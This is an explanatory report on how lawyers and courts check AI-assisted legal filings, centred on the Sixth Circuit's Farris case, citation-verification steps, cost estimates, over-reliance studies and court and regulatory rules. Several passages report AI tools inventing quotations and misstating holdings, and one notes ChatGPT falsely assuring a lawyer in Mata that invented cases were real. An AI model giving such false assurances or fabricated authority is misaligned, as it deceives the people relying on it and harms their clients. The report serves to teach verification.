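Before anyone relies on an AI-assisted legal document, a person has to open its sources and compare them with the statements that cite them. Following the six checks in order, the reader confirms that the authority exists, contains the quotation, supports the statement, is still good law, and applies in this court at this date, then searches for important authority on the other side. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is a useful exercise because the brief misstated the law even though the authorities at issue were real.

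John Farris pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case in Kentucky. The trial judge raised his offence level under the federal Sentencing Guidelines by two for his leading role in the offence, and Farris appealed against the increase. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload case documents to the AI tool CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on that draft for six hours and prepared the reply brief in the same way. The appeal judges became suspicious when they noticed the main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources.

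### The six checks applied to *Farris*

| Claim in the brief | What the source contains | Checks that find the error |
|---|---|---|
| The Guidelines commentary states that mere presence or knowledge does not make someone a participant | The commentary is real, but the quotation is not in it | Quotation |
| *Washington* reversed a role increase because merely facilitating a crime is not enough | The quotation is not in the opinion, and the court upheld the increase | Quotation, support |
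| *Anthony* set aside a role increase because nothing showed that the defendant had directed anyone | The quotation is not in the opinion. The court set the increase aside over a narrow point about counting, and the defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor | Quotation, support, application |

All three sources exist. A database lookup would have found *Washington* and *Anthony*, and a tool that covers only cases would have skipped the Guidelines commentary.

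Checking a quotation takes a minute or two. The reader opens the source and searches it for a few distinctive words. If they are missing, the reader searches other authorities, since the writer may have attached a genuine quotation to the wrong case. The judges in *Farris* did this and found no relevant authority with the same or similar words. If this second search also fails, the reader should treat the whole sentence as unsupported, because deleting only the quotation marks would leave a false statement that is harder to find.

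To check whether a case supports the claim it is cited for, it helps to read first who won and why. A reader can spot the error in the *Washington* citation from the result alone. *Anthony* is harder because the court did set aside the increase, as the brief claimed, so a reader would have needed the court's reasons to see that the case did not help Farris.

The judges did not say that either case was no longer good law, but Howe could have confirmed that before filing only by using a citator. Both cases carried weight in the Sixth Circuit because they were published decisions of that court. But *Anthony* dealt with section 3B1.1(a) of the Guidelines, whereas the judge had increased Farris's offence level under section 3B1.1(c).

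The last check is for missing authority. In *Farris*, the brief already cited one authority against the argument, *Washington*, which had upheld an increase under the same guideline. Usually the reader has to search for such authority. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, cites a judge there who calls one form of omission "jurisdictional slippage", as when a filing ignores controlling decisions of the state's own appeal court.

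A lawyer can check for omissions without writing the brief again by running a fresh search in their own words, looking through later decisions that cite the main case, and reading the relevant part of a treatise. Williams's conclusion that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do is therefore somewhat too strong. But this check has no natural end point, so the lawyer has to decide when to stop.

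The six checks do not cover some faults. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every citation in such a brief can be sound. Finding these faults takes a lawyer who knows the case and compares the draft with what the client has already argued.

### Who checks, and against which copy

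The Sixth Circuit faulted Howe for relying on "staff", rather than himself or another lawyer, to supervise the AI's work. An assistant can look up citations, save copies of the sources and search them for quotations, because none of this takes legal judgement. A lawyer has to decide what a case held, whether it applies and what is missing. Whoever signs a court filing should still read every authority it cites, under the standard the same court adopted in *Whiting*.

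It also helps to have a second lawyer who did not work on the draft check it. Howe spent six hours in the file and missed all the errors, perhaps because people editing a fluent draft focus on the wording rather than the sources.

The checker should get each source from a court's website, an official collection or an established research service, never from the tool that wrote the draft. Karnatak and colleagues recount that a lawyer in *Mata* asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had made up were real, and it replied that they were. An AI summary of a real case is no better as a check, because it may contain the same misreading as the draft. Free copies on CourtListener are enough for most checks of wording and meaning, but some lack official page numbers.

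Searching by name for an invented case may now return a real opinion that discusses it, because courts have written so many decisions about false citations. UNC Law Library, using Charlotin's database, counts about 720 such decisions in federal courts and 340 in state courts. Westlaw adds a warning near the top of these opinions, but it can take a day or two to appear. The checker therefore has to open the search result and confirm that it is the cited case.

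### What the court asked for, and what followed

On 23 February 2026 the court issued a show-cause order, which requires someone to explain their conduct before the court decides what to do about it. Howe had to supply a Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every authority in his briefs and discuss any differences between those authorities and what he had written. He also had to explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used generative AI, how they had checked the citations, and whether he had used AI for any filings in the trial court.

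Howe answered on time and admitted the errors. He said he was not familiar with CoCounsel, had never used it in this way for an appeal brief, and had never been disciplined in a 40-year career. The judges gave him credit for his candour but did not accept unfamiliarity as an excuse. They wrote that lawyers should know how a tool can go wrong even when it comes from a trusted legal publisher, and cited the Stanford study. CoCounsel's maker gives similar advice. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, the company later urged users in its marketing for the product to verify everything, and an article on the company's website is titled *From ‘trust but verify’ to ‘do not trust until verified’*.

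The authorities Howe cited existed, but that did not help him either. He had still given the court false quotations and misleading arguments, and lawyers' duties of competence and candour cover both.

The court refused to pay Howe for any of his time on the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It also sent the opinion to the trial court and the Kentucky bar. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs, and the court had still not decided whether his sentence was correct.

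The order is also a good guide to what a checker should write down. A lawyer who keeps the following for each citation could answer most of the court's questions in an afternoon:

- the sentence in the draft, and the source and page it relies on;
- a saved copy of the source, with a note of where it came from;
- the exact words in the source that support the sentence;
- the citator result and its date;
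- who checked it, and what they changed.

Copying out the supporting words is the most useful part of the check because it makes the checker look for them. A checker who tried this with *Washington* would have found no words reversing the increase, because the court upheld it. The entry for that case might read: "Draft: court reversed. Opinion, pages 983–84: court upheld. Remove, and deal with it as a case against us."

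A general policy of verifying AI output is a weaker safeguard than a record of the check on each citation. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case that Williams describes, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification, and one of its lawyers filed hallucinated material anyway. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much checking the tool and task needed. That could explain why a lawyer would miss a subtle misreading, but an instruction to "verify" is clear enough to cover checking that a citation exists. A record for each citation addresses the simpler problem of skipped checks, since a supervising partner can see which lines are blank.

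### What to read first when time is short

Williams takes three questions from engineering that help to set priorities: how often a kind of error occurs, how much harm it does, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. The checker can start by running every citation through a lookup and searching for every quotation, because both are quick. After that, a sensible order for reading is:

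1. statements that the argument would fail without, beginning with those about what a court held or did;
2. quotations and cases that fit the argument unusually well;
3. important statements with no citation;
4. background points that nobody disputes.

Descriptions of cases come early in the order of checks because software is least able to verify them. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, misrepresented content was the hardest type of error for every system to detect. In *Farris*, a reader following this order would have gone straight to the claim that the court had reversed similar increases.

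A tool's apparent confidence is a poor guide to which parts of a document can be checked later. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law. The models did well on established contract principles but often gave wrong answers with high confidence about recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. The study's measure of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7 percent.

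If there isn't time to read every cited source before a filing is due, the lawyer should remove the citations that nobody has checked or ask for an extension. Those citations can stay in an internal memo if the lawyer clearly marks them as unchecked.

### What checking costs

Suppose a brief has 40 citations and each takes six minutes to check, or four hours in total. Six minutes is enough to open a case, find the passage, read around it and run a citator, but not to read a long opinion in full. Suppose also that the brief would take 15 hours to research and write by hand, but eight with AI. The lawyer must also search for missing authority and replace two cases that do not support the argument, at half an hour each.

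| Item | Hours |
|---|---|
| Time saved on research and drafting | +7.0 |
| Checking 40 citations | −4.0 |
| Searching for missing authority | −1.5 |
| Replacing two authorities | −1.0 |
| Time left over | +0.5 |

The result depends heavily on how long each citation takes to check. If the lawyer only had to check the citations, the saving would disappear at 10.5 minutes each (7 × 60 ÷ 40). With the other two items included, it disappears at 6.75 minutes.

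The example also assumes that the lawyer working by hand reads the cases during those 15 hours, so that checking the AI draft is extra work. A lawyer who normally copies citations from old briefs without reading them would have much more extra work, but should have been doing most of it already.

### Can checking cancel the gain?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that it often does. The argument begins with two features of AI systems. They have no grasp of whether a statement is true, and they do not show how they reached it. Lawyers, on the other hand, have strict duties of honesty and must stand behind everything they produce. They therefore have to verify the output thoroughly, and any increase in efficiency brings a matching increase in the need to verify. Austin's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2026), a short post on the debate, gives the idea as a formula:

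net value of AI = efficiency gains − verification costs

The formula is hard to dispute, but the result is close to zero only if the two quantities rise together, and there is no obvious reason why they should. If a new tool drafts the same brief in half the time, the brief still has 40 citations to check. Yuvaraj argues that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important checking becomes. This shows that lawyers should check carefully, but it does not show that checking will take as much time as the tool saves. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the claim that the two quantities rise together a hypothesis and accepts that the technology is useful in some contexts.

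A better reason to expect checking to take more time is that people write more when drafting is easier. *Who Checks the Citations?* reports that filings are growing in number and that each contains more citations. If the brief in the example grew from 40 citations to 60, checking them would take six hours instead of four, and the lawyer would lose time overall. A firm can avoid this by limiting what it files.

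Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies to Yuvaraj from a practitioner's point of view. It argues that checking has always been part of a lawyer's job and that editing a decent first draft is faster than starting from nothing. It also points out that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long lawyers take with and without AI. The criticism is fair, but the article has no measurements either.

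Slaw's claim that the problem comes from using general chatbots for legal research no longer holds up, since Howe used a product made for lawyers by a leading legal publisher. A reader's comment on the article adds that lawyers who find cases by traditional methods do not waste time looking for ones that never existed. This applies mainly to obscure cases, because confirming that one is missing from every database can take some time. The same reader observes that much of the burden concerns what AI leaves out. The example supports this, since searching for missing authority takes half of the three hours left after checking the citations.

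Better source links would shorten each check. If a link opened the case at the supporting passage and cut the average check from six minutes to four, the lawyer in the example would save another 80 minutes. Software can also do some of the searching. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Yuvaraj's paper rejects automation as a solution because the checking software may have the same flaws. That is a good reason not to let software approve a holding, but a much weaker reason not to use it to search an opinion for a quotation, because a person can see the result at once.

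Lawyers can also save time by checking less when the risk is lower. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes verification as a light burden for low-stakes tasks and a heavy one for core legal work. ABA Opinion 512 allows less checking when earlier tests give a lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. Williams objects that lawyers rarely have such evidence, since published studies do not measure how severe a tool's errors are or how easy they are to detect. Good results on short summaries say little about how reliable a tool is for arguments drawn from hundreds of pages. Without a relevant test, a lawyer has to check everything or accept a risk of unknown size. This objection applies to most lawyers today, but a firm that has tested the tool on its own work can answer it for the tasks it tested.

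The best approach is to use AI for tasks whose results are much easier to check than to produce. Finding a case on an unusual issue may take hours, but confirming that it is on point may take ten minutes. A list of every renewal date in a folder of contracts is quick to verify if each date links to its clause, although a missed clause is harder to spot. By contrast, checking a claim that no court has ever decided a question means doing the research again. Williams suggests breaking a job into parts and using AI only for those that a lawyer can verify.

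In large lawsuits, software sorts a fixed collection of documents into relevant and irrelevant, and lawyers label a sample by hand to measure how many of the relevant ones it found. Courts have accepted this method for more than a decade. Williams explains that it works because the collection is fixed, checking a sample is affordable, and the legal standard is itself a rate. A brief lacks these features, since one invented citation out of 40 is a failure even if the other 39 are good.

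### What a trial with law students found

The most direct evidence on speed and quality comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026). It compared work done using Vincent AI (a legal research tool that retrieves sources), o1-preview (an OpenAI reasoning model) and no AI. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* describes the design. In October 2024, 127 students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan received training and completed six assignments typical of a new lawyer's work, such as a client email, a legal memo and a motion. Each student did two assignments with each tool and two without AI. The graders did not know which tool, if any, had been used.

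Both tools improved the overall quality of the work on several assignments, and o1-preview improved it more. They also raised productivity on five of the six assignments, with statistically significant gains of 50 to 130 percent. The 2025 working paper of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gave the ranges as 38 to 115 percent for Vincent AI and 34 to 140 percent for o1-preview. OpenAI and vLex, which makes Vincent AI, gave the students free access but did not fund the study.

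Vincent AI and o1-preview improved the quality of the work more than its accuracy. Neither tool consistently made the work more accurate, and Vincent AI made it less accurate on one assignment. The researchers found 3 hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI, 11 with o1-preview and 4 without AI. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) advertised Vincent AI's count as "even fewer than humans", but a difference of one hallucination is too small to be meaningful with about 250 assignments per group. The gap between 11 and 4 is also uncertain. If o1-preview and unaided students were equally prone to hallucinate and each error was independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12 percent of the time.

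At the same quality, a productivity gain of 50 percent would cut the 15-hour brief to 10 hours, and a gain of 130 percent would cut it to about 6.5. With the other assumptions unchanged, the result for the lawyer would range from losing 1.5 hours to saving 2. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI speeds up a good first draft, but it does not show whether lawyers would still save time after the checking that a court filing needs. The students' times include whatever checking they chose to do, and the work they handed in still contained some hallucinations. Both tools are two years old, and newer ones may save more time.

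### Over-reliance

People who use automated advice often accept it when they should not. GIPA's *The evidence underneath* summarises a 2026 experiment by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School, in which nearly 1,400 people answered puzzles designed to prompt quick wrong answers. They consulted an AI system on more than half of them. Their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. People who trusted AI more and were less inclined to think analytically were the most likely to accept its wrong answers.

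By those figures, using the AI raises a person's average score as long as it is right more than 37.5 percent of the time. This helps explain why people keep relying on a tool that sometimes misleads them. But a lawyer cannot offset a false holding in one brief with good answers in others. The participants were also solving short puzzles with no sources to open, so the size of the effect may differ in legal work.

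A second Minnesota trial was closer to how Howe worked. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that about 100 students wrote memos from a package of legal materials, some with AI and some without, and that all used AI to revise their second memo. According to TaxProf Blog, AI tended to improve weak drafts and make strong ones worse. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* suggests fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to AI as possible reasons.

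Deference is a plausible explanation, but some of this pattern could appear even if AI had no effect. Unusually high or low scores are often partly due to luck with the grader, so a draft's next score will tend to be closer to average. Everyone revised with AI, so there was no comparison group to show how large this effect was.

There is less evidence about how often people check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* also surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. It concludes that people start checking after a bad experience. The checking could also explain the experience, because students who check more will find more fabrications.

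*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) looked at 153 accounts, posted on Reddit, of using AI for legal problems. A minority of the posters compared answers from several models, and some asked other users to review the advice before they acted on it. Most mentioned no checking. The study concludes that these people acted on the advice because it looked like a lawyer's and reassured them. But some may have looked up the statute and left that out of their posts. Comparing several models is also a limited safeguard, since their answers may all be based on the same outdated law.

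None of these studies measured how well practising lawyers catch errors in AI-assisted documents. Williams, drawing on research into automation in cockpits and clinics, describes the two figures such a study would need: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both are needed because a lawyer who rejected everything would catch every error but gain nothing from the tool.

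### Whether source links give a reader real access

A link beside every statement makes checking faster and reminds the reader to do it, but Karnatak and colleagues explain why it may not be enough. Their framework is for judging whether a particular user has good grounds for relying on a particular answer. It sets three conditions: the system must make its limits clear, let users examine and challenge its answers, and give real weight to users' own knowledge. Doing well on one condition cannot make up for failing another, so excellent links do not compensate for a tool that presents a doubtful rule as settled.

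The ability to examine and challenge answers is what they call epistemic access, and its three parts line up fairly well with the manual checks:

| Part of access | What a legal tool would need | Check it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| A verifiable link between claim and evidence | A link to the passage that supports this sentence | Quotation and support |
| Inspectable retrieval | The other sources it found, and why it chose this one | Application and missing authority |
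| Contestability | A way to reject a source and have the tool correct the answer | Repairing the draft |

An ordinary source link meets only part of the first requirement, because a reader who lands on the first page of a 60-page opinion still has to find the passage. The link also doesn't reveal conflicting cases that the search ranked lower or missed. Karnatak and colleagues point out that the Stanford study tested only the link between claims and sources, so its results don't show how well the same products would do on the other two parts. Vendors may regard details of their search methods as trade secrets, in which case the framework calls for an alternative, such as an outside audit or a summary of the evidence.

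A link can even make things worse. Karnatak and colleagues use the term "misinformed deference" for cases in which users pay attention to misleading signs of reliability. A lawyer who sees a blue link to *Washington*, recognises the case and moves on has taken some care but checked the wrong thing. Karnatak and colleagues propose "calibrated friction", which means slowing the user down in proportion to the risk. They cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice when the software made them engage with a question before accepting its answer. A legal tool could show the passage next to the sentence and ask the lawyer to mark the supporting words before exporting the draft. The prompts should depend on signals such as disagreement between sources, not on the model's stated confidence, which tends to be high whether or not the answer is right.

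The framework sets out what to look for, but it has no scoring method and does not define how much access is enough. A firm can roughly test its own tool in a morning by giving several lawyers 20 linked statements, five of which cite a real case that does not support them, and timing how long they take to identify the unsupported ones. If the lawyers find four of the five at three minutes per statement, the links provide much of the benefit the vendor promises. If they accept most of the five, the links are mainly making them more confident, and the firm should have them check the statements against separately obtained copies of the cases instead.

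## What courts, regulators and insurers check

Courts, regulators and insurers also check AI-assisted legal work, but few look at the AI system itself. Courts usually act after something has gone wrong, and they examine what a document contains and how the person who filed it behaved. Regulators and insurers mainly ask who is responsible and what procedures a firm has.

### What courts require from the person who files

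To deal with AI in court papers, some courts require filers to certify that their citations are accurate, some require them to disclose any use of AI, and others rely on filers' existing duties.

On 15 June 2026, Florida replaced local court orders on AI with a statewide certification rule. Several of the state's judicial circuits had issued their own orders on disclosing AI use and certifying accuracy, so requirements varied across the state. In *In re Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), the Supreme Court of Florida called these orders reasonable but barred lower courts from imposing them. Under the amended rule 2.515, anyone who signs a court filing, lawyer or not, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If that is untrue, a judge can impose anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after hearing from the signer.

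The new clause on citations is stricter than the rest of the rule. Signers already had to represent that, to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", there were good grounds for the document, but the new clause has no such qualification. On a literal reading, a lawyer who checks carefully and still misses a false citation has broken it, though the judge may decide not to impose a sanction. The clause's scope is less clear. Citing an invented case plainly breaks it, and giving a wrong page number probably does. A real case that does not support the sentence, or one that has been overruled, might still count as "accurately cited". For those errors, a judge may have to rely on the older requirement of good grounds.

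Florida's certificate concerns the document, so it applies equally to a citation that ChatGPT made up and one that a lawyer copied from an old brief. The rule does not provide for anyone at the court to look up the citations when a filing arrives, so it can help only by prompting signers to check or by making it easier to punish those who don't. Florida's courts were already acting against false material. Charlotin's database of AI errors lists four decisions by the state's appeal courts in the week before the amendment. In one, the court referred a lawyer to the bar, and in another, the court stopped a litigant from filing anything more without a lawyer.

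Disclosure orders require filers to say how they produced a document. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, quotes several. The federal trial court for northern Texas requires a notice on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires filers to name the tool, explain how they used it, identify exactly which portions it generated, and certify that they have verified every citation.

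Disclosure can help a judge decide which briefs to check first, but it becomes less useful as more lawyers use AI. Suppose lawyers used AI for 100 of 1,000 briefs, and 18 of those 100 contain a false citation. A judge could find the 18 by checking 100 briefs. If lawyers had used AI for 800 briefs, the judge would have to check 800 to find the same 18. In a 2026 survey that Hicks cites, 96 percent of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Disclosure also depends on lawyers' honesty, and the lawyer in *Fletcher* at first blamed faulty online copies of the cases.

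Other courts rely on existing duties about a person's conduct. The judges in *Ayinde* and *Farris* needed no special AI rule to act against the lawyers. Guidance for English judges, which the Civil Justice Council quotes, suggests that they may sometimes need to ask a lawyer to confirm that someone has independently verified AI research. If a person without a lawyer seems to have used a chatbot, the judge can ask what checks they made. It is harder to answer a specific question without thinking than to sign a standard certificate, but the judge has to suspect a problem before asking.

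There is no good evidence on which approach prevents the most errors. Certification has the strongest case in principle because it deals with the citations themselves, adds almost no work for careful filers, and also applies to people who have no professional duties. A general duty to disclose AI use adds little once most lawyers use AI.

### The Civil Justice Council's recommendations

The Civil Justice Council published its final report on 29 October 2026, after a consultation that began in February. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* summarises its 15 recommendations. Lawyers would not have to declare that they had used AI for statements of case (documents setting out a claim or defence), skeleton arguments (written summaries of legal argument) or other advocacy documents, and they generally would not have to name their tools. According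 to Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, the council also decided against making parties apply for permission to use AI.

The interim report gives the council's reasons for not asking lawyers to declare AI use in their arguments. The council considered a declaration unnecessary "provided it is clear who is taking appropriate professional responsibility" for the document. AI is becoming so common in legal software that it may soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used it. A declaration would also raise the question of which uses count, which the council feared would cause delays. Naming the tool might suggest that responsibility had passed from the lawyer to the software. The working group could not agree on whether it should be concerned with AI-based legal research software.

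The council kept to this position in its final report. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) quotes the report's conclusion that regulation should start with "legal representatives and their professional regulators". The council wants a practice direction (instructions that supplement the court rules) to bring together what courts already expect of lawyers who use AI and the sanctions for misusing it.

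The council treats witnesses differently from lawyers. It recommends that a witness of fact, someone who testifies about what they saw or did, should declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement, so that the evidence stays in the witness's own words. The distinction makes sense because a judge can look up a case that a lawyer cites but not what a witness remembers. If software has made a memory sound more certain or more painful, the statement may not show it.

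Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays a Guardian report of a criminal case in which a police officer investigating a serious assault gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother. The officer asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim personal statement, one that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The council's declaration is aimed at this sort of rewriting, but it would apply only in civil cases.

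The wording of the witness's declaration needs to be clearer. In Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, lawyers warn that even routine preparation and research might count as "influencing" the evidence. For example, a witness who asks a chatbot to summarise an old email chain may not know whether the summary has affected their account. The lawyer's declaration proposed in the interim report listed what AI must not do to the evidence, including embellishing, diluting or rephrasing it. A similar list would make the witness's declaration easier to understand and enforce.

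Experts could still use AI to write the substance of their reports, but they would have to declare it in enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence. The interim report cites a 2025 Bond Solon survey of 525 expert witnesses, in which 20 percent said they had used AI in that role. The council also worried that undisclosed use could give one side's expert an unfair advantage.

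No court rule has followed so far. The council can only make recommendations, and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft the practice direction and amend the rules. Individual judges can act faster. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported on 9 November that a judge had given an instruction in line with the council's recommendation on experts.

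The biggest gap concerns people without lawyers, who were outside the working group's remit. The council recommends considering guidance for them "as a matter of urgency". Legal Futures reports that Colin Birss, who chaired the group, has suggested a strict page limit for people setting out their case without a lawyer, to help judges cope with AI-drafted claims. A limit would give judges less to read but would not make what they read more accurate.

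### What the count of court decisions can and cannot show

The best-known evidence on enforcement is Charlotin's database, which he started in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI had made up. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, but excludes allegations about hallucinations that no court has addressed.

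| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| December 2025 | about 712 |
| Late May 2026 | 1,522 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The June 2025 figure comes from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), which points out that *Mata* was not the first case. Eight days before Castel imposed sanctions in *Mata*, another court had dealt with several fake citations from a person without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company's blog, reports that 1,492 of the October entries, about 68 percent, were American. Charlotin's coverage is best where court records are easiest to obtain, so this share does not show that American lawyers are more careless.

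*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the database's latest figures, which appear to show a decline. The database had 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better AI models and tools.

Part of the fall may reflect the time it takes to find decisions. Between 10 October and 23 November, the database grew by 150 entries, but it contained only 117 for the whole quarter that began on 1 October, so at least 33 of the new entries must be older cases. The same thing happened with the 2025 figures. Excluding the 1,390 cases from 2026, the database has 944 from earlier years, but it held only about 712 in December 2025. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise too, so it is too early to say how large the decline is.

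The database's total also depends on several quantities that nobody has measured, so it can rise even while the number of faulty filings falls. Suppose that 10,000 filings a year contain an AI error, someone notices 30 percent of them, courts mention 40 percent of those in decisions, and the database includes 80 percent of those decisions. The database would gain 960 entries a year (10,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8). If the number of faulty filings fell by a third but judges and opponents noticed twice the share, it would gain 1,280, a third more.

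The count also lacks a denominator, such as the number of filings prepared with AI. Charlotin himself thinks hallucinations are not a major problem, because there are not that many cases "all things considered". The database supports the narrower conclusion that courts write about hallucinations in few of the disputes they decide. It doesn't cover errors that nobody noticed or advice that never reached a court.

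British counts have similar limits. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Some of these involved witness statements rather than citations. A barrister's tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 cases across the UK in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

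The database provides little evidence about which tools are to blame. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that filers most often used chatbots, but only six of the 50 most recent decisions listed in late May 2026 name a tool. ChatGPT appears three times, DeepSeek once and Fastcase, a legal research service, twice, once together with Google's AI. The other 44 entries list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". These counts can't be used to rank the tools by error rate, because a widely used tool can appear more often than a rarely used one even if it makes errors less often.

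### Do sanctions deter?

The same 50 decisions show how mild the usual response is. Thirty concerned people without lawyers and 20 concerned lawyers.

| Outcome listed | Lawyers | People without lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8 |
| Warning or admonishment only | 3 | 14 |
| Payment | 2 | 3 |
| Discipline or referral to a regulator, without payment | 4 | 0 |
| Not yet decided | 6 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 5 |

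Only five of the 50 filers had to pay anything, in amounts from $100 to more than $20,000. A lawyer in an Oklahoma divorce case had to pay the most and was also referred to the bar. For people without lawyers, the "other" outcomes included striking out all or part of a document and restricting their future filings.

Losing the right to appear in court can harm a lawyer more than a fine. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, a federal court in Alabama disqualified a lawyer from the case, and from the court for six months, over four false quotations. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who relied on false citations and holdings in three filings. A federal judge barred the lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute, and the lawyer had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

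How well a fine deters depends on its size and on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that checking a brief takes four hours and costs $1,200. If an unchecked brief has a 25 percent chance of containing a false citation and the court catches half of the briefs that do, a lawyer who skips the check has a 12.5 percent chance of getting caught. The average fine would have to exceed $9,600 (1,200 ÷ 0.125) for skipping the check to cost more than doing it. If the court caught every brief with a false citation, an average fine above $4,800 would be enough. A court that ran every filing through an automatic citation lookup could therefore deter lawyers from citing invented cases without raising its fines, though the lookup would do little to catch real cases that a brief misreads.

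The calculation leaves out embarrassment, lost clients and professional discipline, which probably matter more to most lawyers than the fine. It also depends on people weighing the risk. Many of those who file false citations do not know that an AI tool can invent them, so the threat of a penalty cannot deter them. Sanctioning them publicly mainly serves to warn others.

It is unclear from the record whether sanctions work. The number of decisions kept growing for years after the publicity about *Mata*, but so did the use of AI. The apparent fall in 2026 followed both many more sanctions and improvements in the models. Individual warnings do not always work. In *Lowrey v. City of Rio Rancho*, a New Mexico case involving a person without a lawyer, the second database entry lists the outcome as "Warning (again)".

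Almost all these sanctions address a person's conduct or a document. The Oklahoma divorce case is an exception because the court also ordered an audit of the law firm's knowledge base. Unlike a fine, an audit is at least an attempt to find the source of the error.

### When the judge makes the error

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors generated by AI. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion included invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public education. His order misquoted the law and relied on testimony that was not in the record. Lawyers in each case pointed out the errors.

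The judges explained themselves that October in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate wrote that a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to help draft the order. Both rulings had gone out before the judges' usual review. Wingate said that a second clerk now had to review each draft and that staff had to attach printed copies of the cases it cited, much like the record a careful law firm would keep.

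The Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, days after the two rulings were withdrawn. It advises judges and their staff to verify all AI output independently and warns them against delegating decisions to AI. It also encourages courts to set their own policies. Following this advice would have caught the errors in both rulings, but the guidance does not provide for anyone outside the judge's chambers to check that staff follow it.

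English judges have similar guidance. EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence* describes an update that warns them about hallucinations and fake citations. In October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which explains how judges use AI and what safeguards apply. Under the statement, AI may support judges' work but not replace their decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

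These policies govern the conduct of judges and their staff, so the parties still have to catch any errors that get into a ruling. A California appeal court reversed a judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras* in May 2026. Charlotin's database attributes the AI material, which included one invented case, to both a lawyer and a judge. If someone reads them, Wingate's printed copies would also help when a judge takes a false citation from a lawyer's brief.

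### Approving an AI-based law firm

Regulators usually authorise people and firms, not software. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, came closer to examining an AI system when it approved Garfield.Law in 2025. The firm uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. It produces simple court documents, including the particulars of claim that start a case.

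According to the Civil Justice Council, the main conditions were that a human lawyer oversee all the documents and that the firm designate regulated solicitors who remain accountable for meeting professional standards. When the SRA announced the approval in May 2025, it added that the system would not be able to propose case law, because language models are especially prone to error there.

The restriction on case law is probably the most effective of these conditions. It prevents the system from suggesting invented or misread cases, whereas human oversight works only if the lawyer notices them. A debt claim also depends mostly on an invoice, a contract and a few dates, which a person can check against the client's records. But the documents can contain a wrong date or amount, or leave out a defence that the client should expect.

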